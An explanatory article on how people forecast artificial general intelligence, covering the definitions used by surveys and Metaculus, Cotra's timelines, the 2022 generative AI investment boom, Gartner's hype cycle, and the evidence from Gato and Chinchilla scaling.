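# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence and the generative AI boom of 2022

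## What was being forecast when people gave a date for general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which is software that does one job. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* gives the example of a chess champion program that lacks the general intelligence to play checkers. In 2022, new models that wrote, programmed and drew pictures on request led some researchers, investors and forecasters to suggest that AGI might be near. Others thought the evidence didn't justify the excitement. The dates given by the two camps ranged from a few years away to more than a century away. Some of that spread reflected disagreement about the technology, but much of it arose because people were forecasting different events under similar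 names.

Generative AI models produce text, images, code or other content from a prompt, which is the instruction or material the user supplies. For example, Stable Diffusion produced a picture from a sentence, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, held a conversation.

ChatGPT ran on a language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, the program predicts the next piece of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual text, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To answer a question, it predicts what text would follow the question, one piece at a time.

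Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computation without changing the basic method. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on it in 2020. She assumed that training data must grow in proportion to N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about six times the data. As Cotra (2022) wrote in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, research on DeepMind's language model Chinchilla then showed that data should grow in proportion to N itself, so a model ten times larger needs ten times the data.

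Researchers track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare models. Forecasters often use a collection of exam-style questions, on subjects from law to physics, that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled. Another benchmark, APPS, consists of programming problems. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked, since anyone can see whether a model has reached 90%. But a score on short questions may be a poor guide to whether the model could do a week of somebody's job.

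Several kinds of people gave dates. AI researchers gave them in surveys, chiefly AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), whose respondents had published at two major machine-learning conferences. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who enter probabilities on a public website, revise them as often as they like, and earn points for accuracy. Superforecasters are generalists who proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Individual researchers and company executives gave dates in essays and interviews, and members of the public gave them in polls.

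### Timelines and median dates

In this debate, a timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when AGI will arrive. A full timeline is a probability distribution over years, which gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by 2030, by 2040 and so on. The median date is the year by which that chance reaches 50%. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2040. The median is more practical than the average because it can still be calculated when the forecast includes a small chance of "never", which has no year to average.

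Suppose that Anna and Ben, two invented forecasters, both have a median of 2040.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | by 2030 | by 2040 | by 2050 | by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Ben | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |

Anna thinks that either present methods will produce general AI soon or the field will be stuck for a long time. Ben expects steady progress. Anna puts eight times as much probability on 2030 as Ben does, so they would disagree about what to prepare for this decade, even though a newspaper that printed only their median dates would report that they agree.

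If 2030 passes without AGI and neither of them learns anything else, Anna has 60 points of probability left. Her new median is the year her old curve reaches 70%, which is the 40 points ruled out plus half of the remaining 60. That year is 2080, forty years after her old median. Ben has 95 points left, so his new median falls where his old curve reaches 52.5%, only about seven months after his old median.

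Cotra's timeline for August 2022 was shaped somewhat like Anna's, which its median of 2040 does not show. She gave 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. One reader pointed out that this meant 3.75 points a year up to 2040 and then only 1 point a year, a surprisingly steep drop. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base. If that boom had not produced the AI she was forecasting by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions on training and could not keep raising the sum at the old pace, so each further year would add less probability. The reader agreed about the slowdown but doubted that anyone could be sure it would start around 2040.

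A year earlier, in the interview that Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra had made the opposite complaint. She described two clusters of people, one expecting AGI any day now and the other expecting it in perhaps 70 years. She thought their probabilities should have been more spread out, given how little anyone knew. Her own model's estimates of the computation needed to train a suitable system spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

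A group's timeline can be just as lopsided. In July 2025, the median community forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 2 May 2027. The middle half of the probability ran from 28 December 2025, sixteen months before the median, to 9 May 2030, three years after it. Another 1.5% lay beyond 2200.

### Five definitions

All of this assumes everyone has the same event in mind. *AGI* has no agreed test, as *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. People who wanted a usable forecast therefore had to write their own test.

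AI Impacts asked researchers about two targets, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives both definitions in full. Metaculus had two questions with nearly the same title. The easier one now asks about "weakly general" AI, but an earlier version was called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The stricter one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months after the easier one, and the prediction market Manifold copied its tests into a question of the same title. Cotra forecast transformative AI, a term her employer preferred.

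| Target | Whose dates | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | The same survey, as Grace and colleagues report it | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
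| Weakly general AI | Metaculus community | One unified system passes a Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize type; scores 90% or more on a robust Winograd schema test; reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages; and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploring all 24 rooms, within 100 hours of play |
| General AI | Metaculus community | One unified system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; assembles a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or an equivalent, from instructions; scores at least 75% on every subject in the Hendrycks question set and 90% on average; and solves 90% of the interview-level APPS programming problems at the first attempt |
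| Transformative AI | Cotra | AI changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did; in numbers, economic growth becomes ten times faster |

In an adversarial Turing test, a machine must pass as human in conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," for example, "it" must be the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. "Unified" means that the system cannot be a bundle of specialist programs. It must be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees in the game.

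The two Metaculus questions also use different human standards. According to the first question's text, a typical college-educated person could easily complete its tests, which set "an arguably somewhat lower bar". The second question requires only that some people could complete its tests. Neither set requires a machine to hold a job for a month. In July 2022 the site opened another question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), whose title mentions only a conversation test.

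Both AI Impacts targets concern what is feasible. The survey asked respondents to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on the world, whatever form the software takes. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, defined it even more loosely in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Cotra told Filan that this vagueness was partly deliberate, since it avoided arguments about whether a machine has feelings or can love. For her calculations she needed a more precise target, so she used the date at which developers could afford the computation to train a single model that, if copied and deployed everywhere, would speed up growth enough to meet the definition.

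### One system, different answers

A system that runs only on a server could settle the weakly general AI question by chatting convincingly, working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, doing well on the SAT and finishing its exploration of *Montezuma's Revenge* after 80 hours. Without hands, it could not build the model Ferrari that the stricter question requires. It would be further still from HLMI, which requires machines that can do everything, including wiring a new house. It might also have no noticeable effect on the economy.

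A more powerful system would also not necessarily have to meet the criteria of the "weakly general" question first. Suppose a company trains a model that does most of the work of machine-learning research, and AI progress speeds up many times over. By August 2022 Cotra thought that this would be enough to bring about transformative AI. But the model would not strictly meet the weakly general criteria if nobody had set it to play an old Atari game, or if its training data included a dozen SAT papers (the rules allow fewer than ten).

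HLMI could also arrive without transformative AI. If machines could do every task but law, cost or public hostility kept them out of most workplaces, growth might not change. The forum post describes a related problem with the original definition of transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition. Suppose one year's AI would take ten years to transform the economy if progress stopped there, while the next year's AI would take one. The later AI brings about the change, but the definition does not settle whether the earlier AI was transformative.

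The surveys themselves provide the best evidence that wording matters. In 2022, researchers gave HLMI, meaning machines that beat people at every task, a 50% chance by 2060 (AI Impacts first reported 2059). They gave full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2164, about a century later. This gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should seemingly already be able to take over every occupation. The 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) also found a large gap, with HLMI 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

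Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. They note that respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated before they reached the question on full automation, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation look harder. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. The results available in 2022 included only the earlier date, because AI Impacts had not yet analysed the answers on full automation. It warned that an overall estimate would probably be later than its HLMI date. The date of 2164 appeared in the 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues.

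On Metaculus the gap is smaller and easier to explain. In the summer of 2025, the median forecast for the stricter question was July 2032, five years after the median for the weaker one, about the delay one would expect from a harder set of tests.

Even forecasts by one person under one label can assume different levels of AI capability. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that a less capable system would be enough. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would suffice, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. She was still forecasting the same outcome, but her new date was not a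 date for AI that can replace any remote worker.

AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so they may meet these definitions many years apart. In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that if AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. She notes that some serious people say AGI already exists, while others put it a decade or more away. In her view, the term had stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was plainly general in some sense and plainly below human level in most ways.

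Forecasts made at different times are safest to compare when they answer the same question. AI Impacts reused almost all of its 2016 questions in 2022 for this reason, and it warned against comparing the answers with much of a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues had reworded the definitions. Metaculus renamed its easier question but kept the four tests, so readers can follow that forecast from month to month, provided that the forecasters read the full question and not just its title.

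## How did enthusiasm for generative AI build in 2022, and was it a hype cycle?

The models behind the excitement appeared over eight months, and hardly anyone outside the laboratories could use the first ones that spring. On 4 April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and published its test results but kept the model private. Two days later OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI gave access to a small group of testers and opened a waiting list for everyone else. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm.

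Access to generative AI widened from the summer onwards. Midjourney, a picture generator that people used through the chat service Discord, began its open trial on 12 July. On 22 August the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion along with the model's parameters, so anyone with a good gaming computer could run it. OpenAI removed the DALL-E 2 waiting list on 28 September and said that more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million pictures a day. ChatGPT followed on 30 November, free to anyone who registered. Five days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that it had passed a million users. Both user counts are OpenAI's own, and they aren't directly comparable, because the September figure covered people actively making pictures, while Altman's million presumably included many who tried ChatGPT once.

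The picture generators were diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's sentence. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, so a home computer can run it.

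Looking back in 2024, the technology reporter Sharon Goldman recalled in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024) that the phrase "generative AI" had appeared in a 2020 report by the research firm Gartner, but that messages and pitches using it began to fill her inbox only as the summer of 2022 ended. Her inbox is a better measure of publicists' excitement than of the public's, but the timing fits what investors were publishing. On 20 September, Motamedi (2022) wrote in *Words into Action*, for the venture capital firm Greylock, that recent language models had produced "truly awe-inspiring" tools. The best-known essay of that month was Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI*. By 30 September, the newsletter Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) could list several more, and it noted that Sequoia was "literally requesting people start new AI companies".

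### The investors' case

Sequoia's argument was mostly about price and access. Language models had improved quickly since 2015, but until 2022 they were expensive to run and often closed to outsiders. Now they were getting cheaper, and some were free. Sequoia expected a burst of new products, as had happened after the iPhone gave programmers a camera, location data and a constant internet connection to build on. It estimated that knowledge work and creative work employ billions of people, and that generative AI could make these workers at least 10% more efficient or creative, which would be worth trillions of dollars.

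That sum doesn't require dramatic assumptions about the technology. If a billion people each produce $20,000 worth of work a year, a 10% improvement is worth $2 trillion. But the 10% is doubtful. Sequoia cited no study to support it. Its only usage figure was that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was generating nearly 40% of the code in projects where people had installed it. Programmers may still need to check and rewrite the code they accept, so this figure doesn't measure how much work Copilot saved them.

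Sequoia also wrote in the essay that the computation used to train these models had grown a millionfold between 2015 and 2020, which means doubling about every three months. The Decoder, reporting on the essay, reproduced measurements by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found a doubling about every six months from the early 2010s and a new class of models from late 2015 that used 10 to 100 times more computation. Together, these findings imply growth by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000 over five years, at least ten times smaller than Sequoia's figure. Sequoia imagined the trend continuing as a "Large Model Moore's Law", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

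Sequoia had a financial interest in the boom, having already invested in generative AI companies, and it ended the essay by inviting founders to write in. Still, it called the first applications "somewhat gimmicky and thin" and said that questions of copyright, safety and cost were far from settled.

A few weeks later, on 17 October, Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million. The next day Jasper, which sold a writing tool for marketing departments, announced that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Jasper had built its product largely on another company's language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, which dated from 2020.

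These rounds were exceptions in a year when private investment in AI as a whole fell. *The AI Index 2023 Annual Report*, by Nestor Maslej and colleagues at Stanford University, put the 2022 total at $91.9 billion, which was 26.7% less than in 2021 and the first fall in a decade. The total fell again in 2023, but the next edition of the report put investment in generative AI that year at $25.2 billion, roughly eight times the 2022 figure. The boom in generative AI funding therefore came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

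### Products and AGI

Sequoia's essay does not mention AGI. Its business case would hold even if language models never became more than quick, careless assistants, since Sequoia thought first drafts of blog posts and prototypes of logos were already useful. Cotra brought her timeline forward that August mainly because she thought a less capable system would be enough, and that reason did not depend on how many people were making pictures.

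Excitement about AGI and excitement about generative AI products also grew at different times. In the spring, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved to a much earlier date, when PaLM and Gato were research announcements and DALL-E 2 had a waiting list. The publicity and investment came from late summer on. An investor in Jasper could consistently think AGI was a century away, and someone who expected AGI by 2030 could think Jasper was a terrible investment because a later model might do its job for almost nothing.

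This matters for the later arguments about hype. If a company cancels its chatbot because customers dislike it, that is good evidence about the chatbot, and perhaps about the market for chatbots, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Gartner's curve

People who suspected that the excitement would pass often described it as a hype cycle. Gartner, which advises companies on what technology to buy, introduced the idea in 1995. It is a curve with time along the bottom and visibility up the side. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explained what happens at each point:

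1. At the Technology Trigger, a breakthrough or a public demonstration attracts attention. Usually there are only laboratory prototypes.
2. On the way to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, the press discusses what the technology might do to business and society, and start-ups multiply. Many companies look into it, but most do nothing yet. Then early customers push the first products to their limits and the bad publicity begins.
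3. In the Trough of Disillusionment, trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors improve their products.
4. On the Slope of Enlightenment, customers work out where the technology is useful. At the bottom of this slope often well under 5% of potential customers have it.
5. The Plateau of Productivity is mainstream use. It typically begins when about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology.

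Linden and Fenn thought most technologies follow this path because people react to each new technology in the same way. A normal technology takes five to eight years to complete it, and a "long-fuse" technology may take one or two decades. They classed AI as long-fuse and also called it a "phoenix", their word for a technology that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment.

In September 2022, Gartner was not drawing special attention to generative AI. *What's New in Artificial Intelligence from the 2022 Gartner Hype Cycle* (Wiles, 2022), published three weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion, named it once, in a list between causal AI and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). Wiles quoted an analyst who told readers to watch composite AI (which combines several AI techniques), decision intelligence, and edge AI (which runs on devices such as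 sensors and cameras).

Eleven months later, on 16 August, Gartner (2023) announced that generative AI was at the peak of its curve for emerging technologies and would bring "transformational benefit" within two to five years. VentureBeat reported that this was the technology's first time at that peak. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Re-Debuts Atop Gartner’s 2023 Hype Cycle* (2023) described a return, but both accounts can be right if generative AI had appeared lower on an earlier curve. Crouse's *Generative AI and Foundation Models Face Inflated Expectations* (2023) reported that generative AI was also at the peak of Gartner's separate curve for AI.

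After that, the answer depended on the curve, and VentureBeat counted more than 90 curves a year. In July 2024 Gartner (2024) placed generative AI at the peak for procurement, the buying of supplies, and expected it to reach the plateau there within two years. In August Gartner placed it at the peak for finance departments. By August 2025 it was starting to fall into the trough on the main AI curve, according to Today's General Counsel's *Gartner's AI Hype Cycle* (2025), and the Financial Times' *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'* reported the same decline. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) discussed its latest AI curve almost entirely in terms of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and how to govern and pay for them, and it gave no position for generative AI as a whole.

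### Does the curve predict anything?

According to Linden and Fenn, Gartner's analysts choose these positions without a formula, by agreeing on how much hype a technology has and how mature it is. Hype counts for more early on. Placing generative AI at the peak in August 2023 therefore meant, roughly, that analysts saw a great deal of excitement about it. It didn't establish that expectations were inflated, which nobody could determine without knowing what the technology would go on to do.

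The scheme also has a category for almost every outcome. A technology that spreads without disappointment is "fast-track", having skipped the peak and the trough. One that never recovers from the trough is "extinct", one that lingers there is a "ghost", and one that repeats the cycle several times is a "phoenix". Each label may be fair in hindsight, but it is hard to think of a history that would count against the curve.

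Researchers have tried to test the hype cycle anyway. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's curves for 46 energy and utilities technologies from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating electricity from gasified fuel, they compared Gartner's placements with the number of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and proposed that Gartner base it on a mathematical model. Three technologies are a small sample, and power stations take much longer to build than software. But in *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and again found mismatches with its reports. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within other models of how technologies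 develop and without assuming that every technology has all three.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the old charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). Some of the technologies on the 1995 curve had become too ordinary to notice, and others had vanished. Speech recognition, which had seemed nearly ready, took decades longer.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his work. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Others, such as cloud computing, grew without going through that cycle. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten do not recover. These estimates rely partly on Gartner's placements, so they include any errors in its analysts' judgement, and a technology may leave a chart because it has been absorbed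 into another product. Even so, they undermine both the enthusiasts' claim that the trough signals a coming recovery, since most technologies that enter it do not recover, and the sceptics' claim that great excitement signals a coming crash, since many technologies never had one.

### Promises that pay for themselves

Sociologists explain booms like this another way. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues argued that expectations help to produce the future they describe by attracting interest and investment and guiding what people work on. Harro van Lente, a co-author, had earlier described the steps, which begin when someone promises that a technology will do something. If enough people accept the promise, companies and funders put it on their agendas. It then becomes a requirement that the people who made the promise have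 to meet.

Sequoia's essay both predicted a wave of start-ups and called for them. It expected customers' choices to become training data, which would improve the models and attract more customers. Moore's law also influenced the outcome it predicted, because chip makers planned their factories around the expected doubling of transistor counts and spent what was needed to keep up with it.

On this account, a boom can matter even when its investors are wrong. British investors lost heavily in the nineteenth-century railway mania, but the companies used their money to lay track across the country. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* makes the same point about the 2000 crash, in which 135 large internet companies failed after telecoms firms had put billions into fibre-optic cable.

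But a promise cannot make an unworkable method work. Excitement over AI in the 1960s, including over an early chatbot called ELIZA, led to the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when interest and funding fell sharply. The sociological account also gives no rule for predicting which promises will be fulfilled, so it forecasts no better than Gartner's curve. It is useful here because it shows why evidence is hard to separate from enthusiasm. If the enthusiasm of 2022 helped fund the computers that trained later models, people who expected rapid progress were right partly because others shared their expectation.

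### The trough and the users

In the summer of 2024, investors and businesses seemed disappointed with generative AI. The share prices of Western companies driving the AI boom had dropped by 10% in a month. The US Census Bureau found that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than at the start of the year. Tech Monitor reported a Gartner estimate that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial by the end of 2025. It also reported a survey by the software company Asana in which a quarter of IT professionals regretted investing so quickly. In September, an article from the University of South Australia (2024) stated that generative AI "is not transforming business". It cited McDonald's, which had given up on automated drive-through ordering after videos of the mistakes spread on TikTok.

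ChatGPT's user numbers and OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in 2025. OpenAI said in June that its revenue had reached a rate of $10 billion a year, up from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, though it was still losing money. That autumn Altman said that about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, twice as many as in February. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* cited this figure, but also the view of Gartner's John Lovelock that many bosses were sliding into the trough. Both can be true, because a person can start using a chatbot in a minute, while the bosses were disappointed with the slow work of connecting it to company records, checking its answers and changing how people work.

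If the trough means only that managers are disappointed, then generative AI reached it in 2025. Linden and Fenn's description is much stricter and includes fading press interest, failing suppliers and very low adoption. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were still investing heavily in data centres. Gartner has also loosened its description of the peak. In 2003 it described the peak as a time when there was almost no adoption. It now describes it as a time when use of the product is rising but there is more hype than proof, which fits ChatGPT far better.

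Gartner's own forecasts do not fit the old scheme either. In October 2023 Gartner predicted that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications based on them by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2023. This was an easy test to meet, since using a model through a programming interface counted. But 80% is far above the 30% at which the plateau is supposed to start, so the forecast left at most three years to get from the peak to the plateau. In 2003 Linden and Fenn had written that only technologies that skip the peak and the trough move that fast.

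By October 2026 Gartner was describing strong investment but uneven returns. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expected companies to cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or poor risk control. It said customers' worries about generative AI had shifted from what the models could do to whether the applications were reliable and worth the money.

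## What evidence was offered that general AI was near?

In 2022 a few well-known researchers and engineers argued that AGI was close, but their claims differed. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, thought the field had found the method. Elon Musk and the games programmer John Carmack gave dates. Ajeya Cotra reported that her forecast had moved earlier. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, the field could have the right method and still be far from AGI, just as physicists have known for decades how fusion releases energy but nobody has built a commercial fusion power station.

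### Who claimed what

De Freitas posted his claim on Twitter on 14 May 2022, in reply to an article arguing that nothing in Gato pointed towards AGI. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote, in a thread that The Next Web reprinted. The remaining work, he said, included making models bigger, safer and faster, giving them "smarter memory", and finding "INNOVATIVE DATA". "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he wrote. He saw no need for "philosophy about symbols", by which he presumably meant the view that networks need built-in machinery for logic and rules.

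He gave neither a date nor a probability. Better memory was still an unsolved research problem in 2022, so he was claiming more that the remaining problems were of a familiar kind than that the work was finished. He also had a stake in the matter, because he had overseen the Gato project from the start. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Gato was as unreliable as earlier systems.

Musk's statement came about two weeks later, in a tweet to Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quoted him as calling 2029 "a pivotal year" and adding, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had offered him the bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk gave no definition of AGI and no argument, and "surprised" could mean a 70% chance or a 95% chance.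 In May 2024 he expected AGI the next year, and at the end of 2025 he was suggesting 2026, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported.

Carmack, who programmed *Doom* and *Quake*, gave both a probability and reasons. In August 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode *John Carmack*, he said that a couple of years earlier he had put the chance of "signs of life" at 50%, and that "I may be at 55%, 60% now". In early 2023, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he tied the 60% to 2030 and gave 95% for 2050. By signs of life he meant a program that most people recognise as intelligent and conscious, even if it has little economic effect yet. He told Fridman that something like a toddler with learning disabilities would be enough, because engineers and teachers could develop it further. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General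 Intelligence Startup* (2022) summarised the Fridman conversation as saying that he believed AGI was probably less than a decade from the market, a much stronger claim.

His main reason was the small size of the human genome. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the part that specifies the brain at about 40 megabytes. He inferred that the program for a mind that can learn must be short, perhaps a few tens of thousands of lines, and he bet that fewer than six important ideas were missing. But even a short program can take a very long time to find, and the number of missing ideas is hard to estimate.

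Carmack and de Freitas were both optimistic about AGI, but they also disagreed about how to reach it. Carmack thought there was some "smoke and mirrors" in Gato, because other programs had taught it every game it played.

Cotra's statement is the best documented. "My personal timelines have also gotten considerably shorter over this period," she wrote on 3 August 2022 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, put the probability by 2030 at 15%, and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She also calculated how strong her new reasons would have to be. Going from 15% to 35% triples the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54. For the change to be justified, what she had learned and thought through since 2020 had to be about three times as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2036 as in a world that doesn't.

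### Gato: one network, 604 tasks

Gato was the closest thing de Freitas had to direct evidence, because a single network did hundreds of unrelated tasks with the same parameters. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) explained in *A Generalist Agent* that they turned all the data into one sequence of tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a small piece of the data.

- Text became numbers from 0 to 31,999, one for each word or part of a word.
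- Images became a series of squares, 16 pixels by 16, read in order from the top left. The network turned each square directly into a list of values.
- Button presses in games became numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- For continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint, the researchers squeezed the reading into the range from −1 to 1, sorted it into one of 1,024 equal bins, and added 32,000. A reading of 0 falls in the middle and becomes roughly 32,512.

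Like a language model, Gato predicted the next token, and the surrounding software converted that token into a word, a button press or a movement of a robot arm.

Gato was trained mostly to imitate recordings of specialist programs, each of which had learned one task by trial and error. It had about 1.2 billion parameters, and PaLM had about 450 times as many. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, Gato scored above 50% on a scale where random play is 0% and the specialist's score is 100%.

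Gato could reach half a specialist's score on a task and still be well short of human skill. It matched or beat the average person on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average person on 44 of 51. The researchers had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and they took this result as a sign that a larger version would do better. In tests with three sizes of network, the larger ones scored higher, which supported their view. But the Atari comparison also suggests that training on hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato better at Atari, and may well have made it worse.

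For AGI, the important question is whether learning transfers, meaning that practice at one activity helps with another. Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from a smaller version of Gato, then trained it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. In two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job, earlier training on all the other data helped most. Earlier training on only text and images did not help with the pole and worsened performance on the assembly job. In the third task, gathering apples in a 3D world, practice in similar worlds was enough to reach nearly the maximum score, so the remaining data did not help further. In the fourth, Atari boxing, a network that started from random parameters seemed to do better than any that had been trained beforehand.

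Gato did better with a real robot. It had already been trained to put red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers trained it further on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green. It then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on the new demonstrations. Gato's skills therefore transferred, but mostly between closely related tasks, and each new task required further training. In early tests, simply showing Gato a demonstration of an unfamiliar task before it started made no significant difference.

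Getting from these results to AGI requires assuming that developers can keep extending the list of tasks by adding data and parameters, and that the network will at some point pick up new tasks largely by itself. The results on network size give some support to the first assumption. There was hardly any evidence for the second, which matters more because Gato had an expert to copy for nearly everything it did, and no such expert program exists for running a hospital or designing a new drug. The Next Web compared Gato to a games console with 600 games stored on it, which slightly understates the robot results but describes this problem well.

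### Chinchilla and the price of scale

If general AI required only more scale, it mattered how much computation that would take. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, published in March 2022, showed that developers had been using their computation inefficiently. Since 2020, the standard guidance had been to favour very large models and train them on comparatively little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to the method behind that guidance, which extrapolated from the early stages of many training runs rather than from finished ones.

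Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted an equation for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a writer will write next. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

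DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. These numbers give a penalty of 0.05 for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited data, so the shortage of text raised its loss five times as much as the shortage of parameters.

The best split follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation C is about 6ND. And the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N. For Gopher's budget:

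1. C = 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or about 5 × 10^23 operations.
2. Replacing D with 20N gives C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N².
3. N is therefore the square root of C/120, which is about 65 billion parameters.
4. D is 20 times that, or about 1.3 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Minimising the fitted equation directly would give an even smaller model, but the paper's two other methods gave a ratio near 20. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the exam-style questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, over 7 points more than Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about the same computation.

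The finding has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that three sets of figures for the sizes of the trained models, which differ by up to 15%, give essentially the same fitted equation and recommended ratio. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other teams also found that data and parameters should grow together, although one found that a lower ratio is best for higher-quality text.

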